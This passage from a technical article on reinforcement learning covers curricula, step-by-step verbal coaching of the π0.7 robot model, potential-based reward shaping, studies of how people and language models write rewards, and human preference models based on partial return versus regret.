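Besides moving the start, a designer can make a task easier by shrinking the room, removing objects or weakening the opponent. Narvekar and colleagues divide curriculum building into generating the practice tasks, ordering them, and transferring what the agent learned from one to the next. The order depends on what the tasks have in common. An easy task that shares nothing with the final one wastes time, and one that rewards a habit the final task punishes can do harm.

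Transfer is simplest when the agent continues training the same policy. If the final task has different observations or actions, the designer may have to transfer something other than the policy, such as the agent's value estimates. The TurtleBot's lure lesson was a small curriculum of the simpler kind, and the robot's forgetting under TAMER showed how such transfer can fail.

A fair test of a curriculum has to count the time spent on preparation. If an agent learns the final task in 1,000 attempts instead of 5,000, but first spent 6,000 attempts on easier tasks, the curriculum has lengthened training by 2,000 attempts. It may still be worthwhile if the easier attempts are much safer or use far fewer resources, or if the agent would otherwise never have learned the task.

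### Curricula designed by people

Many of the researchers behind COACH also studied whether ordinary people can design a curriculum. In *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks* (2018), Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues used a game like Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes objects around a small building. Participants who weren't experts in machine learning chose a series of practice tasks to prepare an agent for a harder one. Their curricula led to better overall performance than training from scratch.

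The participants also followed recognisable principles when they selected tasks, and the researchers improved their learning algorithm by building these principles into it. Changing how the agent received evaluative feedback within each task didn't change which curricula were better, so in this game, at least, the choice of tasks mattered separately from the feedback. The evidence is limited to one kind of puzzle, though, and training from scratch is a weaker baseline than a good automatic curriculum.

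Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment*, later built a platform on which a person watches the agent's performance during training and makes the task harder or easier. They wanted agents to reach the skill level the person preferred, which is useful for a game opponent that should be neither too strong nor too weak. They report that the agents' performance followed the person's choices, which is different from helping an agent learn something it could not otherwise learn.

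The best-known large example is Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that Sony's researchers trained to race in the driving game Gran Turismo. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues describe it in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022). One skill it needed was the slingshot pass, in which a car follows closely behind an opponent down a long straight to reduce air resistance, then pulls out to overtake. The opportunity depends on the opponent and might come up a few times in a race or not at all. If opponents always keep to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human driver can easily block it.

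The team asked a retired competitive player of the game to help identify the situations most likely to decide a race on each track. They then built practice scenarios that began in slightly varied versions of those situations. For slingshot passes, they used simple control programs to make the opponents follow chosen lines, including ones that Sophy's usual opponents didn't take. Sophy practised all the scenarios throughout its training, and the team found no need to put them in order.

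Sophy lost a team event against top human players in July 2021 by 86 points to 70, then won the return event in October by 104 to 52. The scores don't show how much scenario practice helped, because the team also enlarged the network, adjusted the rewards and features, and changed the training opponents between the events. The main argument for scenario practice is that the important situations rarely arise in ordinary races.

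An automatic curriculum can estimate an agent's success rate from thousands of starting points and update its choices every few minutes, which no person could do. But it needs a measure of success, and it can only choose among tasks it can generate. A racing expert can point out that a particular corner decides races, even if the agent has never reached it with an opponent alongside. A person can also choose the scenarios and have a program set how often the agent practises each one.

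### Talking a robot through a new task

A person who knows a lock's combination doesn't need to arrange the agent's practice. They can call out each turn, as long as the agent understands the words and can make the turn. Physical Intelligence's model π0.7, released in April 2026, is a prominent test of this kind of coaching on real robots. The company's earlier work on Recap used "coaching" to mean physical corrections, but here it means step-by-step instruction in words.

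In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a vision-language-action model with about five billion parameters. Their earlier models received a short description of the task, such as "clean the kitchen". They also trained π0.7 on descriptions of the current step, such as "open the fridge door", so a person can give the robot one step at a time while it works.

The main example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance for which the team had deliberately collected no demonstrations of the task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes three stages:

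1. The robot received only the overall command. After a few false starts it completed part of the task, but it didn't finish.
2. A person gave it one instruction at a time, including "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". It did much better.
3. After several coached attempts, the team used the instructions to train a high-level policy. This second model takes the camera images, the overall task and the instructions so far, and produces the next instruction. The robot could then carry out the task with nobody speaking.

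The third stage is essentially behavioural cloning of the coach's words. The high-level policy learns what the coach would say next, and π0.7 turns each instruction into arm movements as before. This saved considerable work because nobody had to steer the robot's arms to record new demonstrations. But the robot learned only which step comes next and when to begin it, and the movements came from skills π0.7 already had.

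Ai and colleagues tested this on five tasks: loading the air fryer, emptying it, toasting a bagel, scooping rice into a cooker, and moving food from a microwave to a fridge. On all five, the robot did roughly as well with the high-level policy as with a live coach. They also coached their two previous models through the air-fryer and bagel tasks, and both did very poorly.

The team thinks the older models didn't follow instructions well enough to be coached. Another experiment supports this, in which they told the robot to do the reverse of its training data, which showed robots putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. The older models struggled, while π0.7 did much better. Coaching depends on this ability, since a robot that keeps to its habits won't benefit from being told to do something new.

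The coaching results measure task progress, the share of the available points that the robot earned. Loading the air fryer is worth four points, one each for opening it, picking up the potato, putting it inside and closing the fryer. A robot that opens the fryer, picks up the potato and then drops it has made 50 percent progress without completing the task. Progress can therefore be well above the success rate. When experienced human operators folded shirts with an unfamiliar pair of robot arms, they averaged 90.9 percent progress but succeeded in only 80.6 percent of attempts. Controlling the same arms without coaching, π0.7 made 85.6 percent progress and succeeded in 80 percent of attempts.

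Ai and colleagues say that π0.7's success rate often exceeds 90 percent on tasks in its training data and reaches 60 to 80 percent on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. That range isn't specific to coaching, and the company ran all the tests itself, mostly against its own earlier models.

Verbal instructions often leave out details that matter. "Open the fridge door", for example, doesn't specify how to grip the handle. So the team trained another network to produce subgoal images, which show roughly what the robot's cameras should see if the step goes well. The program makes new images whenever the instruction changes, or after four seconds. Language coaching worked best with these images added, and in the microwave-to-fridge task they were critical to success.

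### A rise from 5 to 95 percent

Several news reports mention a much more striking result, a rise in the success rate from 5 to 95 percent. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives these as the rates for a robot using the air fryer without instructions and with a person guiding it. Inc. Russia instead attributes the rise to the wording of the command.

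Exame's report draws on an interview that the company gave to the technology site TechCrunch. According to Exame, Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, said there that the fault sometimes lies with the people, who aren't good at what Exame calls "agile engineering". She presumably meant prompt engineering, the practice of finding wording that a model responds to well. That reading would fit Inc. Russia's version.

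The French site Clubic, in *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises*, gives no percentages but describes the same kind of improvement. It cites Ashwin Balakrishna, another of the company's researchers, as saying that rewording the instructions raised the success rate on one task without changing the model or adding data. The 5-to-95 figure therefore most likely describes people learning to give better instructions. It doesn't measure how much the robot gained from training on coached attempts, and the paper's task-progress results can't confirm the figure.

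### What a curriculum can't teach

A curriculum helps an agent reach a goal that someone has already defined. Florensa's method needs an example of the finished task and a reward for reaching it, and changing where the agent starts doesn't correct a wrong reward. In Jueng's grid with a pit reward of 20, even starting the agent beside the goal wouldn't help. Stepping onto the goal from there has a return of 10, but walking to the pit has a higher return from up to 12 steps away, so a well-trained agent would go to the pit instead.

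Sophy's scenarios had the same limit. They gave the agent more chances to overtake but didn't define fair overtaking. The researchers had to define it in the reward, with penalties for several kinds of collision, and judge from the resulting races whether they had got the balance right.

Verbal coaching can convey more of the goal, since the coach says what should happen next, but the robot must already be able to carry out most of the steps. How much π0.7 had learned about air fryers in training is disputed. Physical Intelligence searched its training data and found two recordings of a robot closing one, along with material from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company says these look quite different from what its robot did. The Decoder, in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, points out that the DROID video shows an arm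 opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the task apart from the object.

Ai and colleagues accept that with so much data they can't be sure which tasks are new. They argue that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is truly new or a new combination of familiar parts. That is true for someone who only wants the potato cooked, but the difference matters to anyone trying to predict whether coaching will work on the next appliance. In another experiment, the team removed the most varied fifth of its robot data and retrained the model. It did much worse on short unfamiliar tasks than a model trained without a random fifth, which suggests that the range of skills in the training data limits what a person can later ask the robot to do.

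Experiments by the AI company Anthropic, which used general-purpose language models to direct robots, also support the conclusion that breaking a task into sensible steps is of little use if nothing can perform them. When the models had to control a robot arm at a low level, newer ones were better at reaching and grasping but completed the full task in only 0 to 5.5 percent of attempts. The models succeeded more often when they could give instructions to a vision-language-action model that could already control the robot's movements.

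Companies still collect data for demanding work. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the best results on harder robot tasks have come from models trained further on those tasks. π0.7 matched Physical Intelligence's specialised models without this further training, but its training data already covered the tasks. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence's October announcement of a service for other companies, invites customers to upload data and fine-tune a model for their own application.

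Some qualities that are hard to write as a reward are also hard to put into words. Ai and colleagues say that the look of a cleanly folded T-shirt, for example, may be hard to express in language. Their model, π0.7, learned about it partly from human judgements. People scored recorded attempts from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the stretches that contained mistakes. The model received these labels during training, along with the length of each attempt. When the robot works, its prompt always specifies a score of 5 and no mistakes. In a test on folding T-shirts and shorts, models trained without this information could get worse as the team added slower and untidier recordings, while models trained with it kept improving.

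## The case for writing the reward, with machine help

People who watched recordings gave the quality scores that helped π0.7 fold shirts neatly. A written reward needs nobody to watch, and it can score 50 million steps for little more than the cost of the computing. It also applies the same standard throughout, whereas the contractors who judged Atari clips made mistakes and disagreed with one another. A learned reward model also takes little computing to run once people have trained it, but it is a neural network, so nobody can read it to find out why one movement scores higher than another. A written reward may be only a few lines of code. Popov's team could trace the flipped Lego brick to the point from which they had measured its height. With a learned reward, they would have had to collect more comparisons and hope that these removed the fault.

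On this view, the way to fix a bad reward is to write a better one, and the hand-written reward that produced OpenAI's inelegant backflip was just a first draft. How far this works depends on whether designers can state the goal correctly, with or without a machine's help, and add guidance without changing that goal.

### Adding guidance without changing the goal

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for steering away. It rode in circles around its starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher the closer the state seems to success. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

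$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent earns a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and pays it back when it returns. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The designer sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt can end, which removes the first term on the right. If the attempt never ends, discounting shrinks that term to nothing. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent can't change where it started. The bonuses therefore shift the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

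In a simpler version of the virtual dog example from the section on coaching, the dog can be far from its bed or near it, and it gets a reward of 1 for climbing in, which ends the attempt. A careless designer might add 1 for every move from far to near. The designer could instead use a potential of 0 for far, 1 for near and 0 for the bed. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a move from far to near then adds $0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$, and a move back adds $0.9 \times 0 - 1 = -1$. Climbing in also adds −1, which cancels the reward of 1.

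| Return when the dog starts far away | Walk straight to bed | Pace back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.9 | 0 |
| With 1 added for each approach | 1.9 | 5.26 |
| With the potential | 0.9 | 0 |

The careless bonus makes pacing the better choice. The potential leaves both returns unchanged but rewards the dog's first step in the right direction, before it has ever reached the bed. If the dog starts near the bed, both returns fall by 1, so going to bed still has the higher return.

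Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of bonus can make the agent prefer a worse policy in some environment, so a designer needs to know more about the environment to use one safely.

The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning, and a misleading potential can slow it down. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which a designer can only estimate. In one of the paper's tests, an agent crossed a grid where each move went in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and in a random one otherwise. The potential was the negative of a rough estimate of the steps remaining, calculated as the number of squares left to the goal divided by 0.8. The 1999 paper reports that potentials of this kind can reduce learning time substantially. Bahrpeyma cites a later result that helps explain why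 they are safe. In the simplest form of Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values, adding a potential has the same effect on learning as starting the table with $\Phi(s)$ instead of zeros, so the potential acts as a first guess that experience can correct.

This works well for sparse rewards, but if the task reward encodes the wrong goal, it preserves that goal too. Some tasks, such as a backflip, have no task reward to preserve.

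### How people write rewards in practice

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then observed 30 people designing a reward. Most of the 30 were graduate students at four American research universities, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research.

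Their agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim was to keep it free of hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. In an hour-long session, participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

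A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step was correct and available from the start. Every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97 percent of participants added some other guidance, and 53 percent submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one arrangement of food and water. Most of these faulty rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners. For adjacent corners, 83 percent of all participants had a correct reward.

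The usual cause was that people ranked the four conditions from best to worst and turned the ranking into numbers, which 83 percent of them did. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. With these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever at 0.3 a step, because a trip to the food risks a long, thirsty walk back at −1 a step. Like the trainers in the section on coaching, most participants treated a reward as a judgment of the current moment, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate.

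Booth and colleagues also asked whether people had fitted their rewards to one algorithm. They trained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and made a final choice that was correct at least in the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 (68 percent) had rejected a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of the algorithms. A separate experiment with 5,196 rewards changed only how heavily the agent discounted the future. The ranking of the rewards under one discount factor was almost unrelated to their ranking under another, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12.

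The 68 percent figure matters mainly to people who reuse a reward with a new algorithm. The 53 percent figure is more worrying, because even an agent that perfectly maximizes one of these rewards will do the wrong thing. That figure comes from an hour's work on a single puzzle, but the puzzle was far simpler than controlling a robot arm, and the participants knew exactly how the researchers would score the result.

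The study also gives some support to written rewards. In a comparison of 107 rewards that participants had written, the plain score was the best for two of the four algorithms tested. Many participants would have done better if they had used the goal alone as their reward, which was possible because the goal had a formula.

### Language models that write and revise the reward

Trial and error is tedious for a person, and a language model can do it all night. The best-known system is Eureka, which researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere introduced in 2023. It works in a loop:

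1. A language model receives the simulator's code and a description of the task, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. The program trains a policy on each one.
3. It scores the policies with a separate measure of success and picks out the most promising reward.
4. The model receives a summary of how training went, writes new candidates, and the loop repeats.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for robots, reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of tasks across 29 simulated environments. Removing the summaries in step 4 lowered the average score on one group of tasks by 28.6 percent.

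Eureka chooses the reward that works best with the same algorithm and settings used in the final test. If the experts wrote their rewards for other settings, then, given what Booth's team found, part of Eureka's advantage may come from a closer fit to the algorithm rather than a better description of the task.

Each search also requires a lot of training, even though evaluating a written reward takes almost no computation. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods of this kind, and its standard search trains 40 policies. Training that many is practical in a simulator but hardly on a physical robot, so most systems search in simulation and then transfer the policy to the robot.

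Transfer from simulation to a real robot can fail completely. Li, Luo and colleagues describe DrEureka, a follow-up that taught a four-legged Go1 robot to walk. A reward that Eureka had found using only simulation produced a policy that didn't move the real robot forward at all. DrEureka added a safety instruction to the prompt, because a policy can score highly in simulation by over-exerting the motors. It also had the language model choose how much to vary friction and other physical properties during training. The real robot then walked at up to 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for the policy trained with a human-designed reward.

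More recent systems automate most of the remaining engineering. In *HARBOR*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents build the simulated task, write the reward and tune the training. They compared its rewards with those from Eureka and a newer method, REvolve, giving all three the same language model and amount of time. They then tried HARBOR's policies on real robots.

| Task | HARBOR in simulation | Eureka in simulation | REvolve in simulation | HARBOR on a real robot |
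|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 88.5% | 0% | 0% | 5 of 10 |
| Put an object in a drawer | 93.9% | 0% | 36.3% | 6 of 10 |
| Lift a box with two arms | 100% | 99.7% | 93.2% | 8 of 10 |
| Grasp with a multi-fingered hand | 96.7% | 93.5% | 95.5% | 9 of 10 |

These policies came from one simulator, IsaacLab. Policies from another, MJLab, succeeded in at most two of ten real attempts at any task. Li, Jin and colleagues attribute this mainly to HARBOR's trouble finding physical settings that gave stable control. HARBOR also had rules of thumb supplied by people, which its rivals lacked. For stacking, it used them to write a reward in stages, each of which counted only after the robot had completed the one before. The results show that machine-written rewards can produce useful behaviour on real robots, but the real-world test did not compare them with a hand-written reward.

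*ENPIRE* (2026) moves more of the loop onto the robot. Its coding agents inspect videos and records of real attempts at tasks such as putting a pin into a hole with 4 mm of clearance, then change the training code to raise the success rate. The agents can work alone because an automatic check detects whether the pin went in. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) notes that people first help to build this check, along with ways to reset the scene and keep the robot safe.

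### What the loop still needs from a person

Step 3 of Eureka needs a measure of success, which the language model doesn't supply. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation, since Eureka can refine a reward but "cannot autonomously define what 'good' performance is". HARBOR's users specify success metrics and desired behaviours. *RDA* (2026) presents an agent that designs rewards, but in its experiments the benchmarks' makers had already written the test for success.

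A measure of success is still easier to write than a reward. A person can often test whether one cube is on top of another in one line of code, while a reward that guides a robot arm to put it there takes many attempts. But a measure of success can also leave things out. In *Hyperagents* (2026), one test task is to write a reward that makes a four-legged robot raise its torso as high as possible. The default reward directly rewards height, and the robot always ends up standing as tall as it can, so a designer who wanted it to jump would have to specify that.

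*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, as Li, Luo and colleagues summarise it, shows how often such omissions matter. Nine of 67 policies for walking and crawling by a simulated humanoid exceeded 75 percent of the reference reward, but two people who watched the results judged all nine unnatural. On these humanoid tasks, people's ratings of whether the robot had done the task correlated with the benchmark's score at only 0.26, compared with 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. The written measure was therefore a reasonable guide when the task was to move an object but a poor one when the manner of moving mattered, which is also where the case for human comparisons is strongest.

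Some generated rewards get even the plain task wrong. Li, Luo and colleagues mention one that was meant to make a robot fold a chair but encouraged it to unfold the chair instead. Testing a written reward before training anything can help catch such errors. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports a test in which people steered a real robot through successful and failed attempts and the researchers calculated the reward for each. Rewards that a language model had written in one go, without feedback from training, ranked a success above a failure about 54 percent of the time, little better than a coin toss. With the paper's own method, which gives the model information about causes and effects in the task, the figure was about 96.5 percent. The 54 percent figure is for a baseline in another team's experiment and doesn't apply to Eureka, which revises its rewards. Still, designers could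 run the same test on any written reward with little effort.

Potential-based shaping does not protect against these mistakes. As Bahrpeyma points out, generated reward code usually replaces the task reward, whereas the theorem covers only bonuses added to it.

### Machines that compare clips

A designer who can't write a measure of success may still be able to describe the goal in a sentence and have a machine judge the agent's behaviour. In RL-VLM-F, a method from 2024, a vision-language model receives a written goal and two images of the agent's behaviour, and chooses the one closer to the goal. Its choices train a reward model, much as people's choices do in the method of Christiano and colleagues. The vision-language model can compare far more pairs than a team of contractors can.

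The main doubt is how accurately vision-language models judge. Li, Luo and colleagues report that on FailBench, a test of whether robots had succeeded at handling objects, the best of 13 detectors built on these models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would score 0.5. They also report that another such judge, in a system called RoboTwin 2.0, was right about only 43 percent of 130 recordings. These figures don't give an error rate for comparisons, because deciding whether an attempt succeeded is a different task from choosing the better of two attempts, which may be easier.

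The kind of error matters as well as the rate. Random slips, which the 2017 algorithm allowed for, tend to average out over many answers. But a model that can't detect whether a gripper is touching a cup will make the same mistake every time, so collecting more of its answers won't help.

Bahrpeyma mentions a safer way to use such a judge, in which its preferences between recordings update a potential. The guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training, as long as each step's bonus uses the old state's potential when the agent left it and the new state's potential when the agent reached it. A poor judge could then slow the agent's learning but couldn't change its best policy. This again requires a task reward that is already correct.

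### Preferences from a rule

Considerate movement among people is a harder case because it has no obvious success test. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, tried to teach it to a robot that crosses a space with six simulated pedestrians. They learned a reward from 2,000 comparisons of short clips, but a rule made every choice:

- If the robot hits someone in only one of the clips, the other clip wins, with a label of 0.9 to 0.1.
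- Otherwise, the clip in which the robot gets further towards its goal wins, with a label of about 0.7 to 0.3.
- The rule then moves this second label by less than 0.1 in favour of the clip in which the robot spends less time too close to pedestrians.

Ranking goals is attractive because it can be easier than weighting them. A designer who puts collisions first doesn't have to state how many metres of progress are worth one collision, as the designer of an ordinary reward does, but the labels still imply weights. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 2.2 between the clips' total rewards, and a label of 0.7 to a gap of 0.85. The rule also fixes how much courtesy counts. Its adjustment for courtesy is too small to reverse a choice, so a clip in which the robot gets a centimetre further always wins, even if the robot crowds people all the way.

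Chen and colleagues trained policies on recorded data with three algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) and tested each policy in 500 simulated crossings.

| Source of the reward | Success with IQL | Success with CQL | Success with TD3BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 93.4% | 36.4% | 82.4% |
| Human comparisons | 93.2% | 82.6% | 62.2% |
| Rule-generated comparisons | 94.6% | 95.4% | 90.6% |

The rule's advantage with IQL is only six or seven crossings in 500, which could easily be chance, but its advantage with the other two algorithms is large. The hand-written reward fell from 93.4 to 36.4 percent when the algorithm changed, the sort of dependence Booth and colleagues warned about.

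It is much less clear that the robot became considerate. Success means reaching the goal without a collision or a timeout, and the rule's two main criteria are avoiding collisions and making progress. The people who labelled clips for the rival reward may have cared about something else, which this test would not have measured. Nobody asked pedestrians or onlookers what they thought of the robot. The test on a physical robot was a demonstration in which it passed five people without hitting them.

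The rule removed the need for human labels, but Chen and colleagues had to decide in advance what counts as good behaviour among pedestrians. Anything they left out, such as whether the robot cuts between two people who are talking, can't affect the comparisons. A person watching the same clips could object to the robot doing this even if they hadn't thought of it beforehand.

A prompt has the same limit. DrEureka's safety instruction, for example, could be written only after someone realised that the robot might overwork its motors. Splitting the specification between a prompt and a separate test also creates the risk that the two won't match. Li, Luo and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot attempts in which about a quarter involved a success test that contradicted the instruction or required something it hadn't mentioned. Having one language model write both doesn't solve this,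 because it can make the same mistake about the task in each.

Specifying the task with a success test is well worth doing for stacking cubes or inserting a pin, because the test is short and a person can check it against a few recordings. But for considerate driving, somebody still has to watch the robot to find out what the rule or prompt doesn't cover.

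## How much a human comparison tells the agent

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and mistakes reduce that. According to *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, people's answers were wrong 5 to 10 percent of the time, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. An answer carries at most about 0.7 bits at a 5 percent error rate and about 0.5 bits at 10 percent.

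Hundreds of such answers can still teach an agent to do a backflip, so they provide enough information for some goals. Researchers disagree about how many other goals this is true of, and about what people mean by their answers. The second disagreement is more serious, because an algorithm that misinterprets people's answers may keep doing so no matter how many it collects.

### Reward collected and regret

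The 2017 algorithm assumes that people tend to choose the clip with more reward in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this the partial-return model, because a clip's partial return is the sum of the rewards inside it. They argue that people instead judge how far the behaviour in a clip departs from the best course, and they measure this by regret. If actions have predictable results and later rewards count in full, the regret of a clip that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$ is

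$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left[(r_1 + \dots + r_n) + V^*(s_n)\right]$$

$V^*$ is the value of a state under the best possible policy. The first term is what the agent could have achieved from the start of the clip. The bracket is the reward it collected during the clip plus what it can still achieve afterwards. Regret is zero if every action was as good as possible and positive otherwise. It equals the negative sum of the actions' advantages relative to the best policy, whereas COACH interprets feedback as an advantage relative to the agent's current policy. To predict a choice, Knox and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry formula but replace each clip's total reward with its negative regret.

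One of their examples has two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip stops just before an unavoidable crash. In the second, the car is already heading for the wall but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the agent earns reward for progress, loses 3 for a crash and loses 1 for a scrape:

| | Speeds towards the wall | Escapes with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
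| Best achievable at the start | 2 | 1 |
| Reward during the clip | 1 | −0.5 |
| Best achievable from the end | −3 | 1.5 |
| Regret | 2 − (1 − 3) = 4 | 1 − (−0.5 + 1.5) = 0 |

The partial-return model compares 1 with −0.5 and gives the first clip an 82 percent chance of being preferred. The regret model compares −4 with 0 and gives the first clip a 2 percent chance. Most people would presumably choose the escape.

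The models also differ when the reward is the same at every step. If an agent loses 1 for each step until it reaches a goal, every two-step clip that doesn't end early has a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose equally often between a clip of walking towards the goal and one of walking away from it. Each step away has a regret of 2, one for the step itself and one for the step back. The clip of walking away therefore has a regret of 4, and the regret model predicts a 98 percent chance that people will prefer the clip of walking towards the goal. Games such as chess and football also have a constant reward for long stretches, because there is usually no score until late in the game.

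### What people chose in a delivery game

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each ordinary move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The participants played the game and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

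Since everyone knew the reward, the researchers could calculate each clip's partial return and regret and see which predicted people's answers better. The partial-return model had a cross-entropy loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50 percent every time. This means the partial-return model gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 54 percent, and the regret model 57 percent. Regret is the better predictor in this game, but neither model comes close to explaining all of people's choices.

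A further check supports the idea that people judge a clip by more than the reward in it. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, with rank correlations of about 0.3.

The researchers then hid the reward and tried to recover it from the answers. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal routes, though the regret model's were usually slightly better. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal routes more often. The researchers had also collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve the partial-return model's results. Without that batch, the partial-return model did worse than choosing moves at random.

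This is good evidence that the choice of model matters when there are few answers to learn from. But the participants had learned the reward in dollars, and the game had predictable moves and few squares. People judging a robot's manners have no dollar values to go by and may not know what the best course of action would have been.

### What the answers can identify

Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning $w$ or losing 10. The gamble is worthwhile only if $w$ is more than 10. A person who always picks the clip with more reward will rank the winning gamble first, the safe option second and the losing gamble third whether $w$ is 9 or 11, so their answers can't show whether the agent should gamble. A person who judges by regret will prefer the gamble if $w$ is 11 and the safe option if $w$ is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses.

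A partial-return judge who sometimes answers at random, in the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, is more informative than a perfectly consistent one, because how often the judge chooses the winning gamble over the safe option indicates how large $w$ is.

Knox and colleagues describe two other gaps in partial-return comparisons. They leave the zero point of the reward unknown, which can reverse the best behaviour in tasks that end on success. If the clips last only one step, they also give no information about how heavily to discount later rewards. Regret comparisons determine the best policies in all these cases. The proof assumes unlimited answers about every possible pair, from people who judge by regret. It doesn't cover someone who prefers a lucky gamble to a sensible refusal, because that person is judging the outcome.

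### Replies to the regret model

If people judge by regret while most algorithms assume partial return, it is puzzling that those algorithms work. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) asks what happens in this case. The number the algorithm learns for each step, and treats as a reward, is then the action's advantage over the best policy. When results are predictable, this advantage is

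$$A^*(s,a) = r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

This is the original reward plus a potential-based bonus with the ideal potential, $\Phi = V^*$, so the best policy stays the same. An algorithm can therefore misinterpret people's answers and still teach the right behaviour. This may partly explain why human comparisons sometimes trained agents better than the true reward did.

This defence is weak because the zero point of the learned numbers is unknown. In the grid where each step gives a reward of −1, pacing back and forth has an average advantage of −1 per step. If the learned numbers are too high by more than 1 at every step, pacing gives a positive average reward and the agent never goes to the goal. Christiano's team removed early endings from their tasks, which also removes this danger, but many practical tasks end when the robot succeeds.

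The regret model is also harder to use. The algorithm has to estimate the best achievable value of each state under a reward it is still learning, and update the estimate whenever the reward changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) accepts that regret fits human answers better but says that partial return remains appealing because it is simpler and much research builds on it. Contrastive preference learning, a method from 2023, avoids the repeated estimates by using people's answers to train the policy directly. Researchers can also keep the algorithm as it is and encourage people to answer in the way it assumes. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they judge.

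Another objection to regret is that it compares the agent with a perfect one. Suppose a robot can carry a glass along a narrow ledge or take the long way round. A perfect robot earns 10 on the ledge and 6 on the long route. A clumsy robot falls off the ledge half the time and loses 10 each time, so it averages 0 there. A person who imagines a perfect robot will prefer a clip of the robot heading for the ledge, and the clumsy robot will learn to take the ledge even though it often falls.

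*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) includes people's beliefs about what an agent can do in the preference model, and bounds how much worse the final policy can be when those beliefs are wrong. Its human study found that these beliefs significantly affected people's preferences and that simple interventions could change them. In its synthetic experiments, it was often worse for the judge to assume a perfect agent. The instructions to people comparing clips should therefore include some account of how capable the agent is.

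### Getting by with fewer answers

Several later methods keep the standard model and aim to learn more from each answer. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists at least six approaches, including unsupervised pretraining, data augmentation and learning from earlier tasks.

The best known is PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel published in 2021. As Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, describe it, PEBBLE added two things to the 2017 approach:

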